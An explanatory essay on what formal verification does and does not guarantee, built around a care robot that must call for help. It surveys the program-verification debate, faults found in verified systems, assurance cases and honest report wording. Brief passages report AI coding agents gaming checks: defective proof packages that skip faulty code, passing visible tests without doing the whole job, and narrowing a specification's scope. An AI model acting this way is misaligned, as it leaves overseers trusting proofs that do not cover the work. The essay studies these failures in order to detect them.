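| The terms are measured correctly | The robot classifies a user as responsive only if she has answered | It mistakes the television for her voice |
| The assumptions hold | The phone network works and an operator answers | A storm brings down the line |
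| The formula implies the goal | A call within four minutes is soon enough | Her heart has stopped, and she needs help sooner |

If the designers checked only what the rules allow, not the robot's design, the second premise includes the claim that the robot obeys its rules. If any of the five premises is false, the user may still get help, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

The second premise is also a problem for verified software. Ma and colleagues prove properties of a translation of each software repair, because their verifiers cannot read the original code. No proof can show that the translation and the original behave alike, so they run both on at least 100,000 generated inputs and look for differences. For two of the three verifiers, an AI agent has to write a further translation before this test can run, and Ma and colleagues consider that step the weakest part of the guarantee.

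### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how much these premises matter. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read its proof, retell it and use the result. Nobody would do this with a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so they thought such a verification could not increase anyone's confidence. They also predicted that a verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a real system.

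Later work has undermined this part of their argument. Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel and a C compiler. A program checks every step of such proofs, so nobody has to read them, but people still have to read the formula being proved.

De Millo and colleagues' other arguments are harder to dismiss. A requirement is informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. A programmer who sees "VERIFIED" does not know the limits within which the program will work, or what it will do beyond them. And people who trust a proof may remove safeguards, which makes any failure worse. They call this the Titanic effect, and their example is Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. The robot's designers would make the same mistake if they removed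 the siren because they had proved that the robot always calls.

Two of their points apply directly to amended rules. The first is that agreement between a program and its specification is useful evidence only if people derived the two independently, whereas engineers usually revise each to fit the other. If the designers keep adjusting R3 and the formula until the two match, the match is weaker evidence that either is right. The second is that a verification may not hold for a program that differs by a single line. This is true, but it matters less now that a computer can recheck a small rule set in under a minute.

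Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked what a proof could do to prevent an accidental nuclear war. In 1960 an American early-warning system mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack, an incident that Ladkin (1996) also discusses in *Limiting Program Verification*. Smith concluded that a program "proven correct" may still not do what people intend. If the people who wrote a specification never considered radar echoes from the moon, a program that reports those echoes as missiles can still comply with it.

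The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that deductive proof is appropriate for algorithms, which are logical structures, but not for programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten researchers replied angrily to this in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, saying that nobody in the field was trying to provide an absolute guarantee. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), describes two calmer replies. Bevier and two colleagues accepted that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but pointed out that if this mismatch made proofs useless, physics would be impossible. Dobson and Randell thought a proof shows only that certain kinds of error cannot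 occur.

Barwise largely agreed with these replies. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits it, as in all applied mathematics. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives the example of Newton's laws, which are accurate enough to land somebody on the moon but cannot explain the behaviour of an electron. Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so by then the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested.

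How well the model fits depends on what the designers are modelling. Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most models in science. But he distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a whole system, which also requires a model of the users and their surroundings. He wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Fetzer's objection is therefore weak against the premise that the robot's processor executes its instructions, but much stronger against the premise that a user who answers "no" has understood the question.

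Leslie Lamport, who wrote a *Letter to the Editor* about the 1979 paper, thinks it contains excellent observations but draws the wrong conclusions about verification. In his view, it presented a choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive supporters.

### Verified systems that failed

Evidence about real systems can show which premises fail in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers and is meant to keep their data consistent. The researchers read the code, tested it with unreliable networks and disks, and found 16 faults:

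| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer connecting the verified code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, so a partial request crashed the server |
| The specification | 2 | The researchers disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed |
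| The verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported success for any program, even one that asserted "false" |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no faults in the protocols, the complicated procedures that the computers use to coordinate. The developers had verified these parts of the systems. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, the researchers found 12 protocol faults, at least one in each system.

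Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the total numbers of faults in the verified and unverified systems. The three verified systems were research prototypes, while the unverified ones had far more features and users, and their faults came from bug reports instead of a deliberate search. The locations of the faults are more informative. Unlike a fault in unverified code, a fault in verified code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verification tool, happens to hide it.

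The connecting layer, the specifications and the auxiliary tools typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so engineers know where to concentrate their tests. A toolkit the researchers built to test these parts detected 13 of the 16 faults. For the care robot, the equivalent is the code that turns camera images into the statement "a person is on the floor" and the command "call" into a phone call.

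One of the specification faults was also a disagreement about the goal. IronFleet's developers agreed that their specification allowed the system to carry out a duplicated request twice, but did not consider this a bug because their definition of consistency did not rule it out. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect each request to take effect exactly once.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two partly verified cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specification and proof code. In one of these, according to Symbolic Software (2026), the specification contained a wrong rounding constant, so the proofs proved the wrong property, much like those for FrodoKEM. Symbolic Software is Kobeissi's company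 and is in a public dispute with Cryspen, the developer of the libraries, so its account is not neutral, but anyone can check the constant against the published standard.

Kobeissi went looking for such faults, so these numbers do not measure how common the faults are in verified libraries generally. Two other cases are more encouraging. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports "several bugs" in nine years of use for HACL*, a library with 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses a verified compression program that an AI model tested with 105 million runs. The tests exposed two bugs, both outside the verified code.

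There is more reason to doubt a specification when an AI agent writes it along with the proof. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) prepared 24 packages of programs, specifications and proofs, and planted a defect in 12 of them. All 24 passed the proof checker. In one defective package, an extra rule skipped the faulty code and supplied the specified result. AI auditors found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 76%.

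A proof can also be correct and relevant but cover too little. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, describes a banking service with a proof that transfers never change the total amount of money. The AI-written contract for transfers did not require the stated user to own the account the money came from. The proof still held, because an unauthorized transfer also leaves the total unchanged. Farchi noticed the omission when reviewing the contract.

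None of this is a reason to rely on tests instead. Ma and colleagues examined AI-written repairs that had passed every hidden test and found that about a quarter were still wrong on some input.

### Four gaps between a wish and the world

Engineers can use these failures to decide what to check besides the proof. Sion and April describe four gaps between what people want from software and what it does in use. They conclude that verifying a program against its specification closes only one of them:

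| Gap | What may differ | Can a proof close it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people want and the specification | No | People review the specification and settle its ambiguities |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | Yes | Testing, where a proof is too difficult |
| Evaluation | The tests the builder can see and the specification | Not by itself | Hiding the final tests from the builder |
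| Model | The assumed environment and the real one | No | Revising the assumptions after incidents |

If the robot's designers verified a model of its software, they have shown that the model satisfies the formula. The code may still differ from the model, so even the conformance gap remains partly open.

The evaluation gap arises because a coding agent can learn to pass the tests it sees without doing the whole job. A proof covers every case in its scope, so it leaves no untested cases there to exploit. But an agent that also writes the specification can reduce the scope. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a loop that adds up numbers, with a proof that covers only the input zero. The agent that builds the robot's software should therefore not be the only one to write the specification.

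Sion and April tested how much independence helps by planting 46 faults in three small services and comparing tests written by different AI agents. Tests by the agent that had built the service detected 85% of the faults on average. When the same model started afresh, without the builder's conversation or tests, its tests detected 95%. Tests by a model from another company detected 85%, so using a different model brought no benefit here, although that model may have been weaker at the task.

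### A calculation with invented figures

The designers may want to know how confident they can be, given the five premises. Suppose that, for the next fall in which a user loses consciousness, they estimate the chance of failure at 1% for the tool, 5% each for the model and the measurements, and 10% each for the assumptions and the formula. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain.

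In 100 such falls, each in a home with a robot from a different team, the tool would be unsound in one case, the model would be wrong in five, and so on. If no case has more than one problem, 31 cases have a problem and 69 have none. If some cases have several problems, fewer than 31 are affected. The chance that all five premises hold is therefore at least 69%, however the problems are related, and at most 90%, because the assumptions alone fail in ten cases. If the problems are independent, the chance is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 72%.

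The 69% is also a lower bound on the chance that the user gets help rather than an estimate of it, because she may get help even if a premise fails, for example if the checker has a bug that did not affect this formula.

The proof contributed part of this. Suppose that before the check, the designers thought there was a 20% chance that their rules allowed the robot to leave an unconscious user without making a call. Without the check, that 20% would replace the 1% risk from the tool, and the floor would be 50% instead of 69%. A perfect tool would add only one percentage point, whereas halving the risks from the assumptions and the formula would add ten. The designers should therefore probably spend their remaining time consulting nurses and phone engineers about those two risks.

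They also have to estimate the risk from the formula after seeing the result, because weak formulas pass more often. Suppose a team writes 100 formulas, and ten are so weak that almost any robot satisfies them. All ten pass. If half of the other 90 also pass, ten of the 55 passing formulas, or 18%, are too weak. Using 18% instead of 10% would lower the floor to 61%.

### Assurance cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries often organise this kind of reasoning as an assurance case. It starts with a claim, such as "an unconscious user gets help", divides it into smaller claims, and gives the argument and evidence for each. They may draw it as a diagram in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation. In an assurance case for the robot, the model checker's result would support one of the smaller claims, and each of the five premises would need evidence of its own:

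- For the tool, the designers could run a second checker and confirm that both reject designs with known faults.
- For the model, they could replay the robot's logs and look for events that the model does not allow.
- For the measurements, they could test how often the robot misclassifies silent, confused and deaf people.
- For the assumptions, they could collect records of network outages and unanswered calls.
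- For the formula, they could use the nurses' verdicts on example traces.

A reviewer can then dispute a specific claim instead of the whole project. For instance, if the only evidence about misclassification comes from healthy volunteers, the reviewer can easily see the gap.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in a 2012 paper how a proof could contribute to a numerical claim about reliability. Engineers usually describe reliability as the chance that a system fails when somebody needs it. A robot that fails in one fall out of 1,000 has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 falls without a failure. Evidence from a proof can instead support the belief that the software has no faults and so will never fail. If the designers are 95% confident of that, they can be at least 95% confident that the software will get through 1,000 or even a million falls without a failure.

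Littlewood and Rushby applied this to systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Suppose the robot's main software fails to call in one fall out of 1,000. The designers add a backup program that is simple enough to verify and has a 5% chance of containing any fault. Both can fail in the same fall only if the main software fails and the backup has a fault. Whether the backup has a fault was settled before the fall, so it does not depend on how difficult the fall is to detect. The designers can therefore multiply the two figures, and the chance that both fail is at most one in 20,000.

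One cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs to get the chance that both fail, because the same difficult fall may cause both to fail. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which the failures of independently written programs were still correlated.

The method works only if "no faults" means that the backup always does what the user needs, so the 5% must cover a wrong formula and a bad fall sensor as well as coding errors. The multiplication also treats both figures as known. The designers would be estimating them, and one mistake, such as misunderstanding what counts as a fall, could make both estimates too optimistic.

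### What to write in the report

The designers still have to describe the result to people who will not read the formula. The following wordings stay within the evidence:

| Result | The report may say | The report may not say |
|---|---|---|
| The formula holds under R3′ | "In our model, under the listed assumptions, a robot that obeys the amended rules calls within four minutes if it classifies a person on the floor as unresponsive." | "Unconscious users will get help." |
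| The formula failed under R3 and holds under R3′ | "The amendment removes this fault from the rules." | "The new rules are safer." |
| The search for conflicts between rules finds none | "We found no conflicts of the kinds that the tool detects." | "The rules can never conflict." |
| The checker runs out of time | "We do not know whether the formula holds." | "We found no problems." |
| The checker returns a counterexample | "The model allows this sequence of events." | "The robot will do this." |

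The second row is most likely to mislead people about an amendment. R3′ protects unconscious users better than R3 did, but it also lets the robot call one minute after somebody has refused help. Whether R3′ is safer overall depends on how often each situation occurs and how much harm it does, and the checker has no information about either.

A counterexample may reveal a real fault, but it may also show something the real robot cannot do, or acceptable behaviour that the formula wrongly forbids. The checking software can be at fault too. In Sion and April's experiment, every finished program was correct, yet under one set-up the tests blocked the program in 14 of 15 runs. The experimenters' software had run some tests incorrectly, but after they corrected this, the tests still blocked the program in eight runs.

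Engineers can at least investigate a failed check by recreating the counterexample on the robot. If the robot leaves an actor lying silent on the floor for five minutes, they have confirmed a fault without having to trust the model or the checker. If they cannot recreate the counterexample, they should find out why before they change the model or the formula to make the check pass.

The report should also list what was not verified, as Sion and April recommend. Their example report, on an online service, lists one requirement as verified, that users can read only their own documents. It lists another as violated, because retrying a payment after a delay creates two transactions. It marks simultaneous retries on several servers as "not verified" because the test environment did not include them. Sion and April leave out an overall trust score because nobody has evidence for how to combine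 such different findings into one number. For the same reason, the robot's designers should not print a figure like 69% unless they can defend all five estimates behind it.
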